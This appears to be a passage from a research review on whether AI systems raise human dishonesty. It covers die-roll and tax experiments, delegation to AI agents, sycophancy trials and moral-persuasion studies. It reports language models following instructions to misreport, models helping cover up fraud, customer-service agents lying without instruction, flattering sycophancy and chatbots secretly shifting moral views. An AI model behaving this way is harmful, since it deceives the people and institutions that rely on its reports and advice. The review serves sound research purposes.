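The 9% that the summary describes as having "cheated" is the share of losing flips that students reported as wins, not the share of students who lied. A rate of 22% could mean that about a fifth of the students lied about every loss, or that all of them lied about one loss in five. The actual pattern was between these two. In the first round, 7% of form users reported ten wins out of ten, which happens by luck about once in a thousand times. They account for roughly 7 points of that group's 24% lying rate, so most of the lies came from students who misreported only some of their losses.

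The form raised the lying rate by about 16 percentage points compared with the call, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 23 points. We can be less sure of the ratio. "Three times" is a very rough figure because it comes from dividing by the callers' lying rate, which is small and could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%.

Students also told bigger lies to machines. Eight or more wins should come up by chance 5.5% of the time, but 8.4% of students who reported to a person and 20.9% of those who reported to a machine claimed that many. Claims of six or seven wins, which look more believable, were about equally common in both groups. Maréchal and colleagues conclude that people lie less to a person because they care what that person thinks of them. They found no sign that fear of punishment explained the result, since students who disliked risk were not noticeably more honest.

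These experiments took place in 2013 and 2014, and neither machine could hold a conversation. A modern chatbot might feel more like a person, but *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Biener and Waeber in which participants were more honest with a human than with a chatbot. Two older studies found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer, although Maréchal and colleagues point out that those studies changed the voice and the human presence at the same time. Replacing a human claims handler with a chatbot probably increases lying. However, most companies have already replaced many of their claims handlers with web forms, and these results give no reason to think that replacing a form with a chatbot would make customers less honest.

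In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues had 380 new participants flip ten coins and report the results on a web form, then let them choose whether to report another ten flips by form or by calling the experimenter. About half chose each. Participants were 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional win they had claimed the first time, so someone who claimed eight wins was about 11 points more likely to choose it than someone who claimed five. The real link between dishonesty and this choice is probably stronger, because the number of wins people claimed also depended on luck.

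This makes it hard to compare claims that arrive through different channels. If customers who plan to lie choose an insurer's chatbot over its telephone line, the insurer could find more false claims in the chatbot's records even if the chatbot did not influence anyone.

### A machine that can check

A claims system may also verify what people tell it. Protte and Mir Djawadi tested 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany to see whether people lie more when the auditor is a machine. Each student drew a card with a number from 1 to 6 and reported the number in private. One student per session then won €15 times the reported number, and everyone else received €7.50.

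An auditor might look at the card before the winner was paid. The chance of a check was 10% for each point reported, so the auditor checked 60% of reported sixes. A check could miss small lies, and the overall chance of a penalty was 10% for each point of exaggeration. A penalized liar received only €7.50 times the number on the card. A winner who had drawn a 2 would receive €30 for telling the truth. Reporting a 6 instead gave a 60% chance of €90 and a 40% chance of €15, or €60 on average.

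The auditor was either the experimenter, who drew numbered balls from an urn, or a computer program that followed the same rules. Some students knew these rules, and others knew only that a person or a machine would decide. Among students who knew the rules, 48% lied to the human auditor and 49% to the machine. Among those who didn't, 40% lied to the human and 58% to the machine. None of these differences was statistically significant.

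The size of the lies did change when the rules were hidden. Protte and Mir Djawadi base their main test on liars only, who exaggerated by 3.7 points on average with the machine auditor and 3.1 with the human. But the auditor may also have affected who lied, in which case the two groups of liars would not be comparable. Comparing all the students avoids this problem. Of the 38 students facing the machine, 18 claimed a 6, compared with 9 of the 43 facing the human, a difference of 26 percentage points with an interval of roughly 6 to 46. Each of these two conditions ran in only two sessions, so I would want to see the result replicated before relying on it.

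The experiment also used an unusual method to identify liars. Of the 100 cards in the urn, 95 were twos, and the researchers counted the remaining cards after each session. Nobody had drawn a card higher than a 2, so every higher report was a lie. The researchers could therefore identify these lies directly instead of inferring them from aggregate results, though the students believed that only an audit could expose them.

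Hidden odds also avoid the drawback of rare prizes, since students who didn't know that sixes were rare had no reason to think that claiming one looked suspicious. But the method stops working once participants tell each other about it, so it is poorly suited to repeated use among the customers of a popular product.

### Taking a machine's advice

An assistant can also influence a person before they report. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Corrupted by Algorithms*. They first paid 367 people to write advice for someone about to report a private die roll. Half stood to earn £3 if the reader reported honestly, and the other half if the reader reported a 6. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an early open language model with six billion parameters, to write similar advice. After screening the texts for coherence, they kept 20 of each kind.

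In the second stage, 1,817 other people rolled a die in private and reported the result, which was worth £0.50 per point. Only one in ten received the money. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 200. One group read no advice, and people in the other eight each read one text for or against lying, written by a person or by GPT-J. Half of the readers knew which had written it, and the rest knew only that there was a 50% chance of each.

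The table shows the results for people who did not know the source. The last column uses the formula for a die with one winning face to estimate the share of people who would claim a 6 after rolling a lower number.

| Advice | Average report | Reported a 6 | Would falsely claim a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone were honest | 3.50 | 16.7% | 0% |
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% | 5% |
| For honesty, by AI | 4.01 | 21.9% | 6% |
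| For honesty, by a person | 3.93 | 19.3% | 3% |
| For lying, by AI | 4.60 | 32.4% | 19% |
| For lying, by a person | 4.59 | 38.9% | 27% |

The AI's advice to lie raised the rate of false sixes by about 14 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 24. Leib and colleagues report that the average report rose by 15%, from 3.99 to 4.60. That percentage makes the change look small because honest reports would already average 3.5. The average exaggeration more than doubled, from 0.49 to 1.10 points.

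Advice from people had about the same effect as advice from the AI, and readers who had to guess which they had read were right half the time. Telling readers that the AI had written the advice did not make their reports more honest. Their average report was 4.62, against 4.60 for readers who were not told. This comparison is fairly weak, because even the readers who were not told knew that the author might be an AI.

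Disclosing that advice comes from an AI does affect how much people like it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants preferred GPT-4's ethical advice to the alternative in 53.7% of dilemmas when they did not know its source and in 47% when they did. But the study measured which advice people liked, and people may follow advice they don't much like if it gives them an excuse to take the money.

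The evidence that dishonest advice increased lying is stronger than the evidence that honest advice failed to reduce it. Without any advice, people exaggerated by only 0.49 points on average, so there was little lying to remove. The 95% interval for the effect of the AI's honest advice runs from −0.28 to +0.31 points, so the advice may have eliminated more than half of the exaggeration. The experiment could easily detect a doubling of lying, but not a reduction of a third.

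The experiment estimates the harm done by bad advice. A real product's effect also depends on how often it gives such advice, which would have to be measured separately. GPT-J urged people to lie because the researchers had trained it to. If an assistant urged people to lie in one of every thousand conversations about a claim, and this raised the rate of false claims in those conversations by 14 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by 0.014 percentage points.

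### Letting a machine report

The largest set of experiments concerns delegation, where the machine makes the report. Köbis and colleagues ran 13 such experiments, with more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the first study, 597 Americans recruited online completed ten rounds of a die-roll task that paid one cent per point, so they could earn at most 60 cents.

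Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others gave instructions to a simple program through one of three interfaces. The first let them write a rule for each possible roll, such as "if the roll is 3, report 5". The second let them choose one of three sets of examples to train the program on: one where the reports always matched the rolls, one where they were sometimes higher and one where they were always six. The third was the dial described earlier, which had seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The last column of the table shows how often someone choosing at random would count as honest.

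| Method | What counted as honest | Share honest (95% interval) | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reports | All ten reports match | 95% (90–98%) | Almost 0% |
| Rules | All six rules match | About 75% (67–81%) | Almost 0% |
| Training examples | Honest set chosen out of three | About 50% (43–60%) | 33% |
| Goal dial | "Maximize accuracy", the first of seven positions, chosen | About 15% (8–19%) | 14% |

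Each interface had its own test of honesty, so the figures in the third column are not on a single scale. With the dial, choosing the position next to "maximize accuracy" counted as partial cheating, even though it would have added only about four cents if the positions were evenly spaced. Some people may have seen that choice as a compromise rather than a lie. The share of honest people was also about what random choice would produce, so on its own it can't show that participants wanted to cheat.

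Other results make the finding hard to dismiss, though. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of the dishonest dial users cheated as much as possible, far more than random choice would produce. Changing the labels on the dial did not alter the results. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers themselves, which avoids the problem of different categories.

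The fairest comparison is between people who wrote rules and people who reported for themselves, because both had to spell out every lie. Honesty was still about 20 points lower among the rule writers, which the researchers had not expected. The two tests differed slightly, however, because the ten rolls that everyone saw (6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3) did not include a 2. Someone willing to lie only about a 2 would therefore count as honest when reporting for themselves and as a cheat when writing rules. I doubt that this explains much of the gap, but a series containing every number would have ruled it out.

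In the second study, a control group of 205 people reported for themselves, and another 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half of the 596 delegated, whichever interface they had, and they were about as honest as the people who delegated in the first study. Because they chose to delegate, comparing them with a randomly assigned control group is not quite fair. Counting everyone who was offered the dial avoids this problem. Of those 200 people, 99 used it, and about 84% of the users asked for some cheating. Even if everyone else was honest, about 42% of the 200 cheated, against 5% of the control group. Offering the dial therefore greatly increased cheating, regardless of who chose to use it.

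### Rolls that the researchers could see

The rolls appeared on the participant's screen and the researchers knew all ten, so they could identify each false report directly rather than infer dishonesty from aggregate results. Without the noise of a private die, about 150 people per group were enough to make the 95% interval for honest self-reporting only eight percentage points wide.

The disadvantage of showing the roll on a screen is that people tend to be more honest, as Köbis and colleagues acknowledge. Their control group was 95% honest, whereas Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that only about 39% of their Zurich students were honest with a real die. The payoffs and the number of rounds differed too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to privacy. But if ordinary people filling in private forms are less honest than this control group, delegation has less room to lower their honesty.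 The experiment is good evidence that vague interfaces encourage cheating, but we can't use it to reliably estimate how many extra lies a deployed assistant would cause.

### Asking for a lie in plain language

Most people now give an AI instructions in words, not through a dial or a set of rules. In the third study, 390 people reported ten rolls themselves and also wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine. The writers classified a quarter of their instructions as asking for cheating, about the same share as with written rules and far lower than with the dial.

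The study found no significant difference between what people asked of humans and of machines. It may have been too small to detect one, or participants may have wanted to be consistent because they wrote both instructions. A later study with 695 people found a small difference. It used a tax task, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of the income and a human agent to declare 85.0%.

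The agents' behaviour differed much more. The researchers gave the die-roll instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents for doing what the instructions' writer wanted. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the human agents' reports and 93% of GPT-4's complied, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax task the figures were 26% and 61%. The wording of the instructions did not explain the difference, because the researchers also gave people the instructions meant for machines and gave machines those meant for people.

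But people who refuse to cheat fully may still cheat in part. A figure in the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues shows how human agents and GPT-4 responded when someone asked them to declare no income. Both declared all of it in 35% of cases. People often compromised by hiding only part of the income, in 39% of cases compared with 4% for GPT-4. Both made false declarations about 65% of the time, but when GPT-4 did so, it usually declared no income at all.

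People may also prefer a dishonest machine. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how different agents had reported past die rolls and let them choose one. Participants favoured dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. An assistant that refuses to cheat might therefore lose some of its least honest users to a competitor.

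### Warnings and newer models

The researchers then tried using warnings to stop the models from cheating. They gave the requests for full cheating to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without a warning, Llama complied with 79% of the die-roll requests and the other three with 98%. The warnings ranged from a general reminder about fairness to a ban: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each warning either in the system prompt, which contains background instructions that users normally don't see, or at the end of the user's request.

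GPT-4 usually reported honestly after any of the warnings. The three newer models usually went on cheating unless the ban came at the end of the request. A ban in that position was also the most effective warning in the tax task, where a specific reminder in the system prompt had no detectable effect. A company whose assistant only handles expense claims could add such a ban to every request automatically. This would be much harder for the developer of a general assistant, who cannot write a separate ban for every form that a user might want to falsify.

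These compliance rates are old, and newer models may behave quite differently. The researchers ran the warning tests in January 2025 on models released between 2023 and 2024. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), language models became more honest when they reasoned before answering, and more so the longer they reasoned. The four models in the delegation experiments answered without the long reasoning that is now common.

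However, not all newer models refuse. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits and then instructed them to help cover up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the tests, and seven did so systematically. The four that resisted were GPT 5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Yet Claude Sonnet 3.5 had agreed to 98% of the requests to cheat on die rolls. A model's refusal to hide a violent crime is evidently a poor guide to whether it will misreport a die roll or pad an expense claim, so developers need to measure compliance separately for each kind of act.

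An AI can also lie without being told to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in 112 cases where the company owed a customer something it would rather not provide. The researchers first checked that the model knew what the customer was owed, so that they would not mistake ignorance for lying. They then measured how often it made false claims when it had an incentive but no instruction to do so, and found large differences between model families. None of these 2026 tests repeats the delegation experiments, because none has people deciding what to ask for with their own money at stake.

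### From requests to false reports

How many false reports delegation produces depends on both the people and the machine. If a share $r$ of users ask for a completely false report, and the agent complies with a share $c$ of those requests, then the share of all delegated reports that are completely false because someone asked for it is

$$r \times c$$

In the die-roll study, 55 of the 390 instructions to machines (14.1%) asked for full cheating. In the tax study, 76 of 695 (10.9%) did. The table combines these request rates with the compliance rates. For human agents in the die-roll task, the table uses the request rate for machines, since the two rates did not differ significantly.

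| Task and agent | Requests for full cheating | Compliance | Completely false reports per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll, human | 14.1% | 42% | 59 |
| Die roll, GPT-4 | 14.1% | 93% | 131 |
| Tax, human | 9.9% | 26% | 26 |
| Tax, GPT-4 | 10.9% | 61% | 67 |

By this measure, GPT-4 produced more than twice as many completely false reports as people did, almost entirely because it complied more often. The result reverses if we count every tax declaration that left out any income. Across all the types of request in the working paper, about 20% of human agents' declarations were incomplete, compared with 16% of GPT-4's. Human agents sometimes declared too little even when the instructions were honest, perhaps by mistake, and GPT-4 did this less often.

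Neither comparison gives the assistant effect for someone whose alternative is to fill in the form alone. A refused user can still do that. If a share $d$ of the refused users go on to submit the false report themselves, the total becomes

$$r\,[\,c + (1-c)\,d\,]$$

Suppose a developer cuts compliance with the die-roll requests from 93% to 30%, and half of the refused users then cheat without the assistant. Completely false reports fall from 136 to 92 per 1,000. Counting only the reports the assistant made would show a fall from 131 to 42, making the new model look about twice as effective as it is. The request rate may also change, since some users will stop asking once they learn that the assistant refuses, and others will learn to make their requests sound innocent.

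## Changes in moral judgement after a conversation with an AI

To say that an assistant degrades its users, we would need evidence of an inclination effect that outlasts the conversation. The experiments with dials and die rolls did not test for one. Several experiments from 2026 come closer by asking people for their moral judgements after a conversation with an AI, in two cases about two weeks later. They found changes in judgements and intentions rather than in honesty.

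### Flattery after a quarrel

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them more than they deserve. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged this person to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with either a sycophantic or a critical model.

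Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on both ratings, with 95% intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
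| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels, but willingness to repair was still about 10% lower. The effects did not differ significantly by whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or by whether participants believed that a person had written it. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues had already reported the first and last experiments in the table, with the same estimates.

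Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. After critical replies from the AI, 75% of the letters apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic replies. The letters were the closest the experiments came to measuring behavior, but the analysis was exploratory, and writing a letter for researchers is much easier than apologizing in person.

People rated the flattering model's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair", partly because, according to Stanford (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

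In a separate test without human participants, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 6,560 statements about harmful or improper acts, such as lying about when documents were sent and pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work. Of the responses that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the act. The models evidently endorsed some dishonesty, but the experiments with people were about quarrels, not fraud.

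The study's best-known figure, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, appears to be the average of differences of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points in three collections of texts. It can't be a ratio, because the researchers chose the Reddit posts so that the human approval rate was zero. Meng's *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, questions the human comparison. In their response, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. This affects the claim that AI is too agreeable, but not the experiments, which compared one AI reply with another.

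### Neutral replies and no AI at all

The experiments have a different baseline problem because they compared only a flattering assistant with a critical one. A one-point gap between the two groups could mean that flattery made people feel more in the right, that criticism made them feel less so, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also had no group that didn't use AI.

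*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study, but the team asked different questions, so this was not a direct replication. The critical model used in the earlier study may have caused much of its effect. Participants may also have taken the neutral replies as approval, in which case both groups received some flattery.

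Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations about personal matters, many of them about doing something unwise or unkind, such as refusing to help someone. The sycophantic model gave more self-centred advice than the other models. Yet by the end, its users scored almost the same as the neutral model's users on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. The two groups' averages differed by 0.01 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The sycophantic model's users were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

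If each flattering conversation added to people's conviction, some sign of it should have appeared within three weeks. But intellectual humility is a general attitude, so measuring it might not detect that people had become more stubborn about one particular quarrel.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, went beyond ratings and paid people for most of the decisions they made. Each of their 1,510 American participants faced ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing $3 with a stranger. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to chat for about three minutes with a chatbot that imitated consumer products, to chat with a more sycophantic version, or to decide without any chat.

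In the ordinary chatbot's replies, 62% of the considerations supported the participant's initial leaning. Yet the chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version did this less, but it did not drive people further apart than no chat at all. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected AI advice to increase the gap.

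The result is evidence against the fear that flattery pushes people to extremes, but it does not show whether people behaved better or worse on average. Suppose that, without a chat, people inclined to share give $2 and an equal number of others give $1. If the chat changed these amounts to $1.20 and $0.80, the gap between the groups would shrink, but average giving would fall by a third.

One of the 30 tasks comes close to measuring honesty. A player who knows a hidden number decides whether to reveal it to someone who must guess it, and the player earns more if the guess is high. Hiding a low number is not quite a lie, but comparing how many people do it with and without a chat would measure an assistant's effect on candour. The comparison would measure only the immediate effect, because participants decided straight after discussing the same task.

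The two teams' results also differ on whether people want flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic model. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The simplest explanation for both results is that people like agreement up to a point, and ordinary products are already near that point.

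### Rules, outcomes and process dissociation

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) present evidence that a change in moral judgement lasts. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and one that reasoned from overall consequences (utilitarianism). In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models, assigned at random, and judged each again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more on their own.

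Lyu and colleagues scored the answers using process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski introduced to moral psychology in 2013. In half the dilemmas, harming someone would do more good than harm, so a rule against harming conflicts with a concern for outcomes. In the other half, a similar harm achieves too little to justify it, so both count against it. Someone who accepts the harm in a conflict dilemma may care about the outcome or may not mind harming people. The dilemmas without a conflict help to distinguish these two possibilities.

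The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability $U$. Otherwise, with probability $D$, the person rejects the harm whatever it would achieve, and in the remaining cases accepts it. This gives the expected share of harms that the person rejects in each half:

$$P_{\text{no conflict}} = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P_{\text{conflict}} = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $U$, and $D$ follows:

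$$U = P_{\text{no conflict}} - P_{\text{conflict}} \qquad\qquad D = \frac{P_{\text{conflict}}}{1-U}$$

Suppose that Anna and Ben each reject the harm in five of the ten conflict dilemmas. Anna also rejects it in all ten of the other dilemmas, so she has $U = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and $D = 0.5/0.5 = 1$. Ben rejects it in only six of those, so he has $U = 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ and $D = 0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. Although they answer the conflict dilemmas alike, Ben's lower $U$ means that he cares less about outcomes, and his lower $D$ means that he objects less to harm. A chatbot that made people callous would move them from Anna's scores towards Ben's, rather than from one moral theory to the other.

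$D$ cannot be calculated for someone whose answers follow outcomes perfectly, because then $U = 1$ and the formula divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore excluded one such person from this study and four from the next. If the outcome-based model had completely persuaded these people, excluding them would make its effect look slightly too small.

The average scores, in standardized units, moved as follows:

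| Model discussed with | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcomes | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model strengthened its own kind of reasoning in users and left the other kind roughly unchanged. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by *d* = 0.53 on rules and 0.73 on outcomes. This means that a random member of the rule-based group would score higher on rules than a random member of the outcome-based group about 65% of the time, while the outcome-based member would score higher on outcomes about 70% of the time. The sample was small, so the intervals for *d* are wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for rules and 0.4 to 1.1 for outcomes.

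Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which is fair for outcomes, where the gap between the groups shrank from 0.94 to 0.77. But the gap on rules shrank by about two-fifths in two weeks, from 0.90 to 0.52, and nobody knows how much of it would have remained after two months.

Another weakness is that 34 of the 160 people recruited did not complete all three rounds. The remaining groups were similar in size, at 60 and 64, but people who disliked their model's views may have been more likely to leave. The repeated dilemmas are a bigger concern. Participants had discussed every one of them with the model, and some may have remembered their verdicts rather than adopted a new way of thinking. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this, but new dilemmas at the end would have tested it directly.

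Their second study tested for effects beyond the dilemmas, though only on the same day. They assigned 274 Americans to one of the two models or to a control group that judged the dilemmas without a model. Compared with the control group, the rule-based model raised the inclination towards rules (*d* = 0.77) and lowered the inclination towards outcomes (*d* = −0.75). The outcome-based model raised the inclination towards outcomes (*d* = 0.67). All participants then imagined their local government was considering 11 new policies and rated how likely they were to vote for each. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the stronger inclination towards rules reduced support for all 11, although none had come up in the conversations. The outcome-based model had no such effect. These estimates are less certain than the shifts in inclination, because the researchers randomly assigned the models but not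 the inclinations, which may be related to policy views for other reasons.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explicitly instructed a chatbot to change people's minds. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below 5. In the other four, the control condition, a chatbot talked about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts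 again.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and then to 4.67, but this comparison includes only 26 people because many participants never gave a rating low enough to be included. Control ratings hardly changed on average. Teng and colleagues report effect sizes between 0.74 and 1.58 right after the chat, and between 1.04 and more than 2 at the follow-up.

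The paper concludes that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those just after the chat. In the strict condition, the rise in ratings was about 0.95 standard deviations at both points.

It is also hard to show that the effect lasted, because people who give an unusually high or low rating one day tend to give a more ordinary one later, with or without a chatbot. This regression to the mean would look like persuasion here, because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ones up. The average of all the control ratings would not reveal it, since falls in high ratings would cancel out rises in low ones.

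Teng and colleagues therefore compared high ratings with high control ratings and low ones with low. Straight after the chat, only the ratings that the chatbot had targeted had moved, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. At the follow-up two weeks later, the targeted ratings had stayed where they were, which the researchers see as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the high control ratings had fallen by then, narrowing the gap, so at least part of the change in the targeted ratings would probably have happened anyway.

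Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. The chatbot shifted these ratings modestly at first, but over the two weeks they no longer differed significantly overall from those in the control condition. If changing how wrong people think an act is doesn't reliably change how much punishment they think it deserves, we shouldn't assume that it changes how they behave.

### From judgement to conduct

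Participants in Lyu's and Teng's studies judged imaginary situations in which they had nothing to gain, whereas someone rounding up an expense claim usually knows that it is wrong and wants the money. Lyu and colleagues cite some evidence that moral judgements are linked to conduct, a 2019 experiment in which Dickinson and Masclet used answers to ethical dilemmas to predict antisocial choices with real money at stake. But this link does not show that changing people's judgements would change their conduct, because both may depend on a trait that a chatbot does not change.

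The models were also unlike ordinary assistants, which are not instructed to move a user's rating of an act up or down and do not argue for the same moral theory in 20 dilemmas in a row. These experiments show that a chatbot designed to take a side can shift moral judgements, but they do not show how far ordinary assistants do so. The sycophantic model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats was more realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial products did, but they measured its effects immediately after the chat.

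A move from one moral theory to another is also not a decline. After talking to the rule-based model, people became less willing to support policies such as torturing terrorists, requiring vaccinations and guaranteeing access to abortion. Few would consider all of these changes bad or all of them good.

A saleswoman who lost the receipt for a real $85 dinner would break a rule against deception by faking a new one. The fake may seem harmless if judged by its outcome, since her employer owes her the money anyway. An assistant that judges acts by their outcomes might therefore lead users to fake more receipts for real dinners without leading them to claim more dinners that never happened.

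To measure a lasting decline in honesty, an experiment would need a task in which lying pays, with no AI present, some time after the last conversation. No published experiment seems to meet all three conditions. In the die-roll game run by Leib and colleagues, people reported their rolls right after reading advice about that report. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* summarizes experiments in which participants cheated by delegating the task to an AI.

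The missing experiment could begin like the three-week trial. Researchers would randomly assign people to discuss everyday dilemmas with an ordinary assistant, discuss them with a more sycophantic version, or write about them alone. Two weeks after the last session, a seemingly unrelated team would invite everyone to a short survey that ended with a private die roll, with a prize for reporting a six. The researchers would then compare the groups' lying rates, keeping everyone in their original group whether or not they had used the assistant as intended. With about 340 people per group, as in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, and a lying rate of 30% among those who wrote alone, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 13 percentage points. Detecting an increase of 5 points would again take about 2,200 die rolls per group, or about 2,600 recruits per group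 if 16% dropped out. Trials on deployed products could recruit that many people more easily.

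## Survey questions that hide each person's answer

A die-roll game shows whether people will lie for a small prize, but not how many of them filed a false expense claim last month. The simplest way to find out is to ask, but people who have broken a rule often deny it. Since the 1960s, statisticians have tried to get more truthful answers by designing questions so that no single answer reveals what the person did.

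### Randomized response

Stanley Warner, an American statistician, proposed the original design in 1965. Suppose an employer wants to know how many of its staff have used an assistant to invent an expense. Each person privately spins a spinner, which picks the statement "I have done this" with probability $p$ and "I have not done this" otherwise. The person says only whether the statement is true, and the employer never learns which statement it was.

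Let $r$ be the share of staff who have done it. They say yes when the spinner picks the first statement, and everyone else says yes when it picks the other one. The expected share of yes answers is therefore

$$y = pr + (1-p)(1-r)$$

and solving for $r$ gives the estimate

$$\hat r = \frac{y-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

If $p$ is 0.75 and 35% of the staff say yes, the estimated rate is (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5, or 20%. $p$ must not be 0.5, because then each person would have a 50% chance of saying yes whatever the truth, and the answers would carry no information.

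As with private coin flips, secrecy costs precision. The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{y(1-y)}{n(2p-1)^2}$$

which here comes to 0.91/n. A direct question that everyone answered truthfully would have a variance of 0.16/n, so Warner's design has 5.7 times as much. With 1,000 people, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points instead of 1.3.

Later versions use the chance device differently. In the forced-response version, it assigns some people to say yes, some to say no and the rest to answer truthfully. In the unrelated-question version, it assigns some people a harmless question instead. The same formula covers all the versions. If someone who did the sensitive act says yes with probability $t$, and someone who didn't says yes with probability $f$, the estimated share of people who did it is $(y-f)/(t-f)$, where $y$ is the share who said yes.

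### The crosswise model

The crosswise model needs no spinner. The person reads the sensitive question together with a harmless one whose odds the researcher knows, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February. They then report only whether their two answers are the same or different. If $q$ is the chance of a yes to the harmless question and $s$ is the share of people who report "same", then

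$$\hat r = \frac{s+q-1}{2q-1}$$

This is Warner's formula with $q$ in place of $p$, because the mother's birthday replaces the spinner. For January and February, $q$ is about 1/6, so if the rate were 20%, 70% of people would report "same". The variance is about three times that of a truthful direct question. Supporters of the design also like that neither answer looks like a denial, so a nervous person has no obviously safe choice.

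### List experiments

A list experiment hides the answer in a count. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, gave 457 Vietnamese students four harmless statements, for example that they had received the highest mark in a subject or planned to take summer courses. Another 467 students, chosen at random, saw the same four plus a fifth, that they had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. Everyone reported only how many of the statements they agreed with. The averages were 1.821 for the short list and 2.058 for the long one, and the difference is the estimated share who had cheated:

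$$\hat r = 2.058 - 1.821 = 0.237$$

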